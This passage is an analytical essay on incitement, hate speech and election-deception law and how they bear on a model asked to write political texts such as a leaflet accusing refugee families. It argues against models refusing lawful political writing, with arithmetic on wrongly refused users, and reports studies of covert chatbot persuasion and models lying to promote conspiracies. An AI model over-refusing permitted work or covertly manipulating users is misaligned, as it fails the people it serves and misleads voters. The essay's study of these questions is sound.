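All these legal systems allow the state to punish someone who urges an angry crowd outside a hostel to burn it down now. South Africa does so under its criminal law, and its Constitution does not protect incitement to imminent violence. The Rabat test covers only attacks on national, racial or religious groups, but Article 19 lets a state protect public order or people's rights by punishing other calls to violence.

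Direct and public incitement to genocide is also an international crime, as UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* explains. The international offence does not require imminence, but even for genocide, the US statute covers only people who urge imminent action that is substantially likely to follow.

The US Supreme Court, the Strasbourg court, the African Court and the UN Committee also broadly agree that people must be free to criticise their leaders harshly. Many governments ignore this, but they cannot justify doing so by claiming that these bodies disagree.

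The systems disagree most about speech that attacks a group without calling for immediate violence. US law generally protects a leaflet that calls refugees vermin, while many European laws make it a crime. The systems also disagree about denying a genocide and about urging people to commit a serious crime at some unspecified time.

### Danger and dignity

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the argument for requiring immediate danger. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that newspapers should be free to publish the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for expressing the same opinion, aloud or on a placard, to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The mob is much more likely than newspaper readers to act on it at once. The Brandenburg test uses similar reasoning but also requires intent, which Mill's example does not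 mention.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hateful publications can do damage even if nobody becomes violent. People need to be confident that they can work, shop and send their children to school without defending their right to be there. Waldron calls this equal standing "dignity". A poster telling shopkeepers not to serve Muslims undermines it for every Muslim who walks past, and lets other bigots know that they have company. He distinguishes this damage from hurt feelings, which he doesn't think the law should prevent.

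If Waldron is right, imminence is the wrong requirement, because the harm grows for as long as the posters stay up. He also worries more about print than about angry speech, because print lasts. Mill would tolerate the Station Road leaflet unless a mob had gathered outside the families' homes, but Waldron would object even if the street were quiet, because he thinks the leaflet makes the families insecure.

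C. Edwin Baker, an American free speech scholar, defended hateful speech on grounds of autonomy. He argued that a state must let people express their own values, and that speech usually causes harm only through listeners who decide for themselves how to respond. His argument is a good reason to blame an arsonist more than the person who wrote a leaflet he read. It is less convincing when applied to the Syrian families, because they did not choose to feel unsafe.

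Ronald Dworkin, another American legal philosopher, based his argument on democratic legitimacy. He thought a majority could fairly enforce a law against discrimination only if its opponents had been free to argue against it, including in hateful terms. Waldron replied that most hate speech laws still let people make the argument in more moderate language. A voter can oppose immigration without calling immigrants vermin. But Waldron's reply doesn't work for *Féret*, where the Strasbourg judges accepted a conviction based partly on a party's policy proposals.

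Nadine Strossen, a former president of the ACLU, argues in *HATE* (2018) that officials use vague hate speech laws against minorities and dissidents, and that countries with such laws have not become less hateful. The abuses that the Rabat experts described support her first claim.

Her argument about effectiveness is harder to assess. Countries often pass these laws because hatred is already a serious problem, so comparing them with countries without such laws reveals little about whether the laws work. Waldron's claim is also hard to test, since researchers would need to separate the effect of a leaflet from everything else that makes a minority feel unwelcome.

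The risk of abuse also depends on the courts. Germany's Constitutional Court is willing to overturn weak convictions, but a critic of the government has less protection where judges cannot safely rule against the politicians who want him prosecuted.

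## What about persuasion and deception that incite nobody?

Even the broadest European and African incitement laws do not cover a one-sided campaign speech or a forged notice about a polling station. Other laws cover some deception, but hardly any restrict honest persuasion, however effective.

### Three ways to deceive a voter

Suppose a campaign manager asks a model for three texts, all untrue:

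- **False content:** a leaflet, in the campaign's own name, claiming that the mayor took a bribe from a builder.
- **False source:** a letter over the mayor's signature, announcing that he will close the library.
- **False voting instructions:** a text message telling one neighbourhood that voting has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday.

People call all three "disinformation", but they do different kinds of harm. The mayor can answer the leaflet, and voters can decide whom to believe. The letter is harder to answer because voters think they have already heard from him. The text message can stop people from voting, whatever they think of the mayor, and the polls may have closed before anyone corrects it. Courts tend to protect false content the most and false voting instructions the least.

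### Lies about candidates and policies

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the armed forces, and a federal law made the lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down that law, six to three. Four justices reasoned that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, and that the government could expose impostors by publishing a list of medal recipients.

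Justice Stephen Breyer and one colleague agreed with the result but would have allowed a narrower law. Breyer thought political lies were more likely than most lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting them was also more dangerous because a prosecution could change an election's result. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates.

The mayor could still sue for defamation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), he would have to prove that the campaign knew the bribery claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. British law goes further by making it an offence to publish false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, though not about policy. In 2010 an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas from Parliament over leaflets that falsely linked his opponent to violent extremists.

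South Africa's Electoral Act forbids people to publish false information to influence an election. Before the 2014 vote, the opposition Democratic Alliance sent about 1.5 million people a text message saying that an official report "shows how Zuma stole your money" to build his home. The report had found that President Jacob Zuma benefited improperly from public spending, but it did not accuse him of theft.

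The Constitutional Court ruled seven to three for the party in *Democratic Alliance v. African National Congress* (2015). Five of the seven held that the Act covers only false statements of fact, and treated the message as a comment on the report. The other two thought the Act was aimed at falsehoods that endanger the election itself. The dissenters read the message more naturally, because "shows" sounds like a claim about what is in the report. But their approach would have left judges to decide, weeks before a vote, how harshly a party may summarise an official finding.

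Laws against publishing "false news" give the state even more power. In 1999 a Zimbabwean newspaper, *The Standard*, reported that the army had arrested soldiers for plotting a coup. The military detained and tortured the editor, Mark Chavunduka, and the reporter, Ray Choto. Prosecutors charged them with publishing a false statement likely to cause "fear, alarm or despondency", an offence that carried up to seven years in prison. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2000 because almost any important news might alarm somebody and the state did not have to prove that any harm had followed.

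In 2018 the ECOWAS Court, West Africa's regional court, ordered Gambia to repeal or amend its false news, sedition and criminal libel laws after exiled journalists sued. Such rulings don't always last. Zimbabwe's parliament reintroduced similar offences, and in 2021 prosecutors charged the journalist Hopewell Chin'ono with an offence the courts had already struck down.

A model that refused to write any doubtful political claim would therefore be stricter than courts in the US, Europe and Africa. Refusing to invent a bribery allegation is easier to justify, because the manager has already admitted that it is untrue.

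### Speaking in someone else's voice

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes (realistic but fake audio, images or video). One required large platforms to act on deceptive posts that users reported. The other, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it.

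Judge John Mendez ruled against both in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) covers the platform law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found several faults in AB 2839:

- It penalised fakes that could harm a candidate and ignored those that helped one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
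- It went beyond fraud and defamation, because nobody had to have relied on the fake or suffered an actual injury.
- It was vague, and the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections.

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers, adds that the judge thought a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". California has appealed.

The objection about viewpoint is good. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that the Texas Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to enlarge the crowd in an ad. The enlarged crowd could mislead voters about her support, but AB 2839 was aimed at fakes that hurt candidates.

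A narrower law against faking a message's source has a better chance. The justices in *Alvarez* assumed that the state may punish people who impersonate officials. Federal election law also forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for a rival on a matter that damages that rival, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission confirmed that this applies to AI. The forged letter about the library would count as faking a source, although the federal rule covers only federal elections. AB 2839 would not have covered the letter, because it applied only to audio and visual media.

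More than thirty states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a law firm's guide. Most require a label, and some ban certain deepfakes. OPB (2026), a public broadcaster, reported that Oregon was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a failed Republican congressional candidate, over videos he posted during his primary campaign. The case is an early test of the state's disclosure law.

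Labeling political messages as AI-generated may do little to make them less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. But those messages made ordinary arguments, and an argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. A label on a fake video of a mayor is more useful, because viewers learn that the event never happened.

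### False instructions on voting

In a 2018 case about clothing at polling stations, the US Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Officials only need to know when and where voting takes place to enforce such a law, so they don't have to judge anyone's politics.

Convictions have still been hard to win. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, and people texted the number from at least 4,900 phones. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. An appeals court reversed the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he agreed on the plan with anyone else. The ruling left open whether one person acting alone, perhaps with a model's help, would have committed a federal crime.

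The consultant Steve Kramer combined a false source with misleading instructions. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November, though voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting then. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but in June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

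These acquittals and reversals are weak grounds for a lenient refusal rule because they concerned the evidence and the wording of particular statutes. A false polling date also has no value as political argument.

### The EU's rules on advertising and AI

The EU's political advertising regulation, 2024/900, has mostly applied since 10 October 2025. It requires each advertisement to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and the election and discloses any targeting, but it does not restrict what campaigns may argue. Online, advertisers may target people only with data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. They may not profile people by religion, ethnicity, political opinion or other sensitive traits.

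Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with a law that does not ban any opinion. Small parties therefore lost a cheap way to reach voters.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, so the ban doesn't cover a one-sided speech, but it might cover a chatbot that poses as a neighbour to frighten pensioners out of voting.

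The law firm Cobalt and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) both confirm that Article 50's labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, though the duties are lighter for obvious satire.

Published AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that reviews its AI-written leaflet before printing can usually leave the label off.

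AI companies must also put a machine-readable mark in what their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Companies that break the labelling rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

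Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Republicans say AI ads are cheaper and easier to make (Axios, 2026, *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*).

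*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an AI-made advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Of 220 videos that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October, more than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI.

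These totals are a poor measure of deception. They include what campaigns paid to show an advertisement, even if AI supplied only a background shot of a handshake. They are also incomplete. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers rely on disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, and that no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. The totals also omit speeches, letters and text messages written with a model, because nobody can reliably spot them.

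*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 entries and found that 58 misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, most often by imitating them in video or audio. False sources are therefore a common form of AI political deception, and a rule against them would address a real problem.

### How persuasive are the models?

A ban on deception would still let a campaign use AI for honest arguments. Some people think even that is dangerous, because the arguments may be too persuasive.

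*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

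| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
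| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

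In a separate test, people who had talked to an AI or a professional canvasser could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also vanished. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and most voters would not spend a quarter of an hour debating a campaign's chatbot.

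In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

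Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into a debate. The result is reassuring about a model with a hidden slant on one policy. It is weaker evidence about a campaign that sends persuasive messages to voters, because the campaign raises the subject itself.

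Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them either. In the experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so political opinions may be harder to change. Even so, the EU's duty to disclose chatbots is easier to defend as a matter of honesty than as a way to limit persuasion.

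### Does tailoring a message help?

Targeted persuasion is political messaging built around the traits of a person or demographic group. It worries people because it seems to exploit private weaknesses, and some companies restrict it for that reason. The evidence is mixed on whether it works better than ordinary messages.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which personalising the arguments made little difference and adding more facts helped much more. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 details about each reader and found that its tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. But in 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that in live debates GPT-4 clearly outperformed human opponents only when it had personal information about them.

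The larger studies therefore suggest that tailoring has a small benefit at most. But tailoring can do harm without being more persuasive. A campaign could promise farmers a subsidy and tell environmentalists it will abolish that subsidy, and each group might never see the other's message. This is a stronger reason to require campaigns to publish their advertisements, as the EU does, than to refuse a user who wants a leaflet for farmers, since candidates have always spoken differently to farmers and students.

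### Does scale justify rules stricter than the law?

A campaign with a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a human canvasser could, and the experiments suggest that each would be more persuasive. On this argument, societies tolerate one-sided political speech partly because it takes effort to produce, so once it becomes easy to produce and highly effective, a developer should decline requests that the law still allows.

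Some legal systems accept a version of this argument. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight. The government wanted to stop wealthy groups from dominating a powerful medium. The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), calling the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Both cases concerned limits on money or a medium that applied regardless of the speaker's opinion, so neither supports refusing to write a speech because it is convincing.

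Persuasion is also the purpose of political speech. Opposition parties win power by changing people's minds, so a rule that protected campaigning only when it was ineffective would protect incumbents. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A model that helps a candidate find her best arguments does the work of a speechwriter, whom many candidates cannot afford.

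The claim about scale is also weaker than the laboratory results suggest, because a campaign must first get people to pay attention. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 1 per cent of voters finish a conversation with its chatbot, and that the lasting effect on them is the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The average shift across all voters would be

0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 points

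on a scale of 100. Repeated conversations might add to this, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 by traditional methods. That is cheaper, but it is not close to free. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the laboratory effects have carried over into real politics.

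A lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. Campaigns are also still learning to use the models.

Even if AI persuasion proves to be a serious danger, the danger comes mainly from automated conversations. In the study of 19 models, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single fixed message. A developer could therefore restrict software that argues with thousands of voters, particularly if it hides who is behind it, and still let its model write a speech for anyone who asks, since that speech has to compete for attention like any other.

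Requiring a model to be accurate is better than limiting how persuasive it can be. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could strengthen belief in a theory as well as weaken it. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. A candidate could still use a model given this instruction to make an honest case as forcefully as she liked, but the instruction would not settle disputes such as whether Zuma "stole" public money.

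Scale also gives developers political power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies with the most persuasive models could sway a contest by choosing which positions those models will argue for. If a model writes strong speeches for one side of a referendum and weak ones for the other, the same bias affects every campaign that uses it. A developer worried about scale therefore has reason to check that its model applies refusals equally to both sides.

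## Can tests written for human speakers be applied to a model's draft?

A judge in an incitement case rules after the speech has been given. Witnesses can describe the crowd, prosecutors can produce the speaker's messages, and the court knows whether a riot followed. A model has to decide before the speech is given, often with only the request as evidence.

Suppose the council candidate from the Rabat example asks a model, "Write a leaflet saying the Syrian families on Station Road are criminals and must leave before summer." The model could write the same words a court would later read, but it would lack most of the facts that would decide the case.

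### Whose intent?

The user's intent matters most, because she will choose whether to publish the leaflet and who receives it. Her request shows that she wants the families to leave, but not whether she hopes the council will rehouse them or the neighbours will frighten them away.

Some users do reveal their purpose. If she had added "I want them too scared to stay", the model would have better evidence of intent than many prosecutors get. A harmless explanation is weaker evidence, because a user who intends harm can give one too.

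Lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University concern what a company could have learned from a user's messages. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the company can't hide behind the First Amendment.

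Guessing intent from ordinary requests would produce many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask for an angry speech about a refugee hostel and 10 of them want someone to attack it. A model that judged intent correctly 95 per cent of the time would refuse about 9.5 of those 10, but also 5 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. The share of refusals that stopped someone who meant harm would be

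9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 0.02

or about one in fifty. That might be acceptable for bomb-making instructions, but it is a poor result for political speeches.

The model's own intent is little help in applying these tests. Brown describes an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that language models cannot even make assertions, because losing credibility is not bad for them in the way it is for a person. Other philosophers are willing to call some AI systems agents. But even if a model has goals, the Brandenburg test depends on whether someone wanted a crime to happen, and a model that writes what the candidate requested gives no sign of wanting anything to happen on Station Road.

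Developers have intentions, but rarely about a particular leaflet. A company that trains a model to write persuasively has no view on Station Road and will probably never learn of the request. Courts face a similar difficulty in libel cases. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements from its AI tools, and he must prove "actual malice", the standard of knowing or reckless falsehood from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory, in which the chatbot's output allegedly incriminated Google. That output would be weak evidence, because chatbots can also invent a company's motives.

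South Africa's test for hate speech is easier to apply to a draft, because it depends on what a reasonable reader would take the speaker to intend. A model can apply it to the leaflet without guessing what the candidate privately wants. But the reasonable reader also considers who is speaking and when, and the draft alone doesn't establish either.

### When will anyone use it, and where?

Judging imminence requires knowing when a draft will be used, and the model usually doesn't know. The candidate might hand out the leaflet tonight, keep it until next year's election or decide that it is a bad idea. When Gregory Hess said "later", the timing was ambiguous even to people who had stood in the street with him.

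Likelihood is just as hard to judge. The model can't see the crowd, and it may not be able to tell whether the user is a mayor or a fifteen-year-old. It may also have no information about last month's arson attack, which counted heavily against the candidate under the Rabat test.

A model can ask the user for some of these facts. However, people who plan violence have a reason to lie, and most other users would find it strange to explain their plans to a writing tool. Questions are most useful when the answer would change the draft. If the candidate says the leaflet is for a council consultation, for example, the model could address it to the council and leave out the street name.

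### Does a private draft have a smaller reach?

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) argued that extent, one of the six Rabat factors, seems less worrying for chatbots. They used this point to criticise chatbot rules on hate speech that seemed even stricter than those of social media. They thought the other five factors "do not so obviously change" for chatbots.

They are right about extent if the question is what effect a single draft has before its user publishes it. Their view of the other factors is less convincing, because context, the speaker's status and likelihood depend on circumstances that a social media platform can often observe but a chatbot usually can't.

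A developer also isn't judging a single draft. Its refusal rule applies to everyone who makes a similar request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20,000 people ask for leaflets accusing local refugees of crime, that 5 per cent of them distribute the result, and that each leaflet reaches 500 readers. The total audience would be

20,000 × 0.05 × 500 = 500,000

which is far more than the 2,000 homes near Station Road. Mei describes political misinformation made with generative AI as spreading at "unprecedented scale and speed", and a rule that treated each draft as a private document would miss this.

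Like a legislature, and unlike a judge, the developer is writing a rule for thousands of cases, so it can reasonably consider their combined effect. But the total overstates the harm that the model adds, because many of these users would have written a leaflet anyway. It also does not show whether any one of them wants violence. A large audience is therefore a good reason to be careful about what a model writes by default, but a poor reason to treat any particular user as a criminal.

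### Two simple rules that don't work

If a developer applied the Brandenburg test literally, its model would write almost anything. No crime is imminent while only the user has seen the text, and the model rarely has proof of intent. It would write the Station Road leaflet. If the user gave no date, it would also write a speech urging people to burn down a hostel. Users would get more help by explaining less. The rule would be more permissive than US law, which also punishes threats and solicitation.

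The opposite approach is to judge only the words. A model might refuse any text that urges violence or calls an ethnic group vermin. This rule is simple to apply, but it would stop a history teacher from getting an annotated extract from an RTLM broadcast, and a novelist from getting help with a Klan leader's speech. It would also hinder satirists, who have to imitate bigots' language to parody them.

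| Request | Brandenburg applied literally | Words alone |
|---|---|---|
| A speech urging people to burn down a refugee hostel, with no date | Write | Refuse |
| The same speech, for a crowd already outside the hostel | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same speech, for the villain of a novel | Write | Refuse |
| An annotated RTLM extract for a history lesson | Write | Refuse |
| A polite note of tonight's meeting place, from a user who says his friends are bringing petrol to burn the hostel | Probably refuse | Write |

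The polite note is the second most dangerous request in the table, after the speech to the crowd, and its wording gives no sign of the danger. A US court might call writing it facilitation rather than incitement, but either way the judgment depends on the user's explanation.

The novelist's explanation is less reliable, because someone could claim to be writing a novel and then read the speech at a real rally. The risk is smaller if the model writes a whole scene set in a fictional town, with characters who interrupt the speaker. A rule based on how easily someone could reuse the text is harder to evade than one based on the user's stated purpose.

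### Is a model's output speech?

Developers can refuse requests whether or not the law treats a model's output as speech, but that legal status affects how far the US government can dictate what they refuse. A law ordering models to refuse harsh criticism of the president would almost certainly fail in court if the First Amendment protects the output, and would be easier to defend if it doesn't.

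The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, writing with Peter Henderson, argued in 2023 for protecting a model's output. Brown explains that they rely partly on the developer's role in training the model to produce some kinds of content and avoid others, and partly on the user's right to hear arguments. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) supports the right to hear. The Supreme Court recognised in that case that refusing a visa to a Belgian Marxist affected the Americans who wanted to listen to him, though it ruled for the government. Mei adds that people write the prompts and design the systems, so protecting the output also protects human expression.

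Critics reply that a model doesn't mean anything by its words. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without "communicative intent". This is a reasonable objection to giving a model rights of its own, but a weaker one to the listener's right, because a reader can learn from a text or be persuaded by it regardless of what produced it.

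Figueroa (2026) points out in *The Mutations of Machine Speech* that courts had already faced this problem with search engines. In 2003 an American court treated Google's ranking of websites as a protected opinion. In 2014 the EU's highest court treated search results as the processing of personal data and let people ask for links about themselves to be removed. European law can therefore regulate a machine's output without first deciding whether it is speech.

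The main American case on chatbots ended without a ruling on whether their output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* on the company's app for AI characters, killed himself. The developers asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports.

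*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge's First Amendment analysis as cursory. She declined to send the question to an appeals court early. The parties then settled, and she confirmed the case's dismissal on 7 January 2026, according to Legal Newsline. Her ruling resolves little, because she didn't decide that chatbot output is never speech and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

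The unanswered question of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output could bring the Brandenburg test back into cases that don't involve rallies. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the Washington think tank AEI, predicts that if the output is protected, most lawsuits over harm from it will fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement. The test would be a poor fit, because Brandenburg concerned a speaker stirring up other people, while Garcia sued over a chatbot's private conversations with her son.

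Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said at a panel in Washington in September 2026 that some, but not all, of what AI developers do is expressive (NetCaucus, 2026). That seems right, because a rule about which political opinions a model may express threatens free speech much more than a rule requiring an age check.

### When the company publishes the words

German courts have been more willing to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's words. On 6 August 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a reply to a user on X that listed organisations as heavily dependent on state money. The list included the German campaign group Campact, with the claim that it got a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money.

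Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The company had offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges saw no reason to treat the post differently because an AI had written it. In their view, readers might even trust it more, because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. They held that xAI had made the words its own by presenting them on its account. The order is a preliminary injunction, issued without a full trial.

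In May 2026 a Munich court reached a similar conclusion about the AI summaries in Google's search results (LG München I, 2026). Some summaries had linked a publishing house to companies accused of scams, although none of the web pages Google cited did so. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements because only Google can influence the AI and its algorithms. They also rejected the argument that readers could check the links. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor.

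Neither ruling covers a leaflet that a user requests in private. Grok posted its claim publicly, and the Munich publisher complained about an accusation that Google's software had made up. The Station Road candidate supplies the accusation herself and decides whether anyone else will see it. If a company adopts a statement by publishing it, then she adopts the leaflet when she hands it out. The Munich court's point about control is harder for developers to answer, because the model determines most of the wording even though the candidate chooses the subject.

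### Should a model help with anything lawful?

One answer is that a developer should help users write whatever they may lawfully say. The digital rights group EFF argues that a chatbot's output reflects the user's instructions and often expresses a human being's ideas. On this view a model is like a word processor, which nobody expects to block a political leaflet. The rule would also keep company employees from deciding which opinions deserve help.

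In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output should be treated as speech because otherwise the government would decide what models may say. This is a good argument against state control, but it doesn't show that a developer must accept every lawful request. If a company's choices about its model are speech, the company is free to decline such requests.

The larger problem is that speech can be lawful without other people having any reason to help with it. American law protects some vicious speech because judges don't trust officials to decide who goes to prison for it. That concern doesn't apply when a company declines to write a call for arson, since the refusal sends nobody to prison, and human speechwriters turn down clients over much milder requests.

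Speechwriters are easier to replace than models. If one speechwriter dislikes a candidate's views on immigration, the candidate can hire another. If the few companies with the best models all refused to express the same lawful opinion, its supporters would be at a real disadvantage. Developers therefore need a better reason for refusing than their own disagreement.

### Does writing the text make the developer a participant?

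The competing view is that someone who writes a speech for another person takes part in what that person does with it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that developers should answer for the real harms their chatbots' text causes. A company that expected to pay for those harms would probably refuse to write some things that its users could legally say.

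The developer's level of involvement depends on what the model adds. If the candidate pastes in her own leaflet and asks for spelling corrections, the model adds very little. If she asks for the most damaging things anyone could say about the families, the model has to invent the accusations, so the developer bears more responsibility, even if the two leaflets end up looking the same.

Responsibility also depends on knowledge. A speechwriter who works for the candidate knows the town and has probably heard about the fire, while the developer knows about neither. AI companies are unlikely to concede intent the way the publisher did in *Rice v. Paladin*. But a developer can predict that some of the people who ask for a call to arson will use it. Pharmacies similarly restrict dangerous drugs without knowing which customers would misuse them.

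Taken too far, the argument would rule out much political writing. Printers and ghostwriters often work for people they disagree with. If writing a speech meant endorsing it, a model couldn't help both candidates in the same election. It would also have to avoid most satire, because a joke that the developer didn't write might offend somebody.

The argument is strongest for text that urges violence against real people. A developer can reasonably drop the imminence requirement for such text, because very little political debate depends on a model helping to write calls for arson. The same rule can still allow a villain's speech in a novel or an extract in a history lesson, because neither urges anyone to attack real people.

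The Station Road leaflet is harder because it doesn't call for violence. The candidate has offered no evidence that the families are criminals, and they are few enough for neighbours to identify. A model that wrote the accusation would help spread a serious and probably false claim about them, which is a good reason to leave it out. The model can still argue as forcefully as she likes that the council should house refugees elsewhere, because that is a policy opinion.

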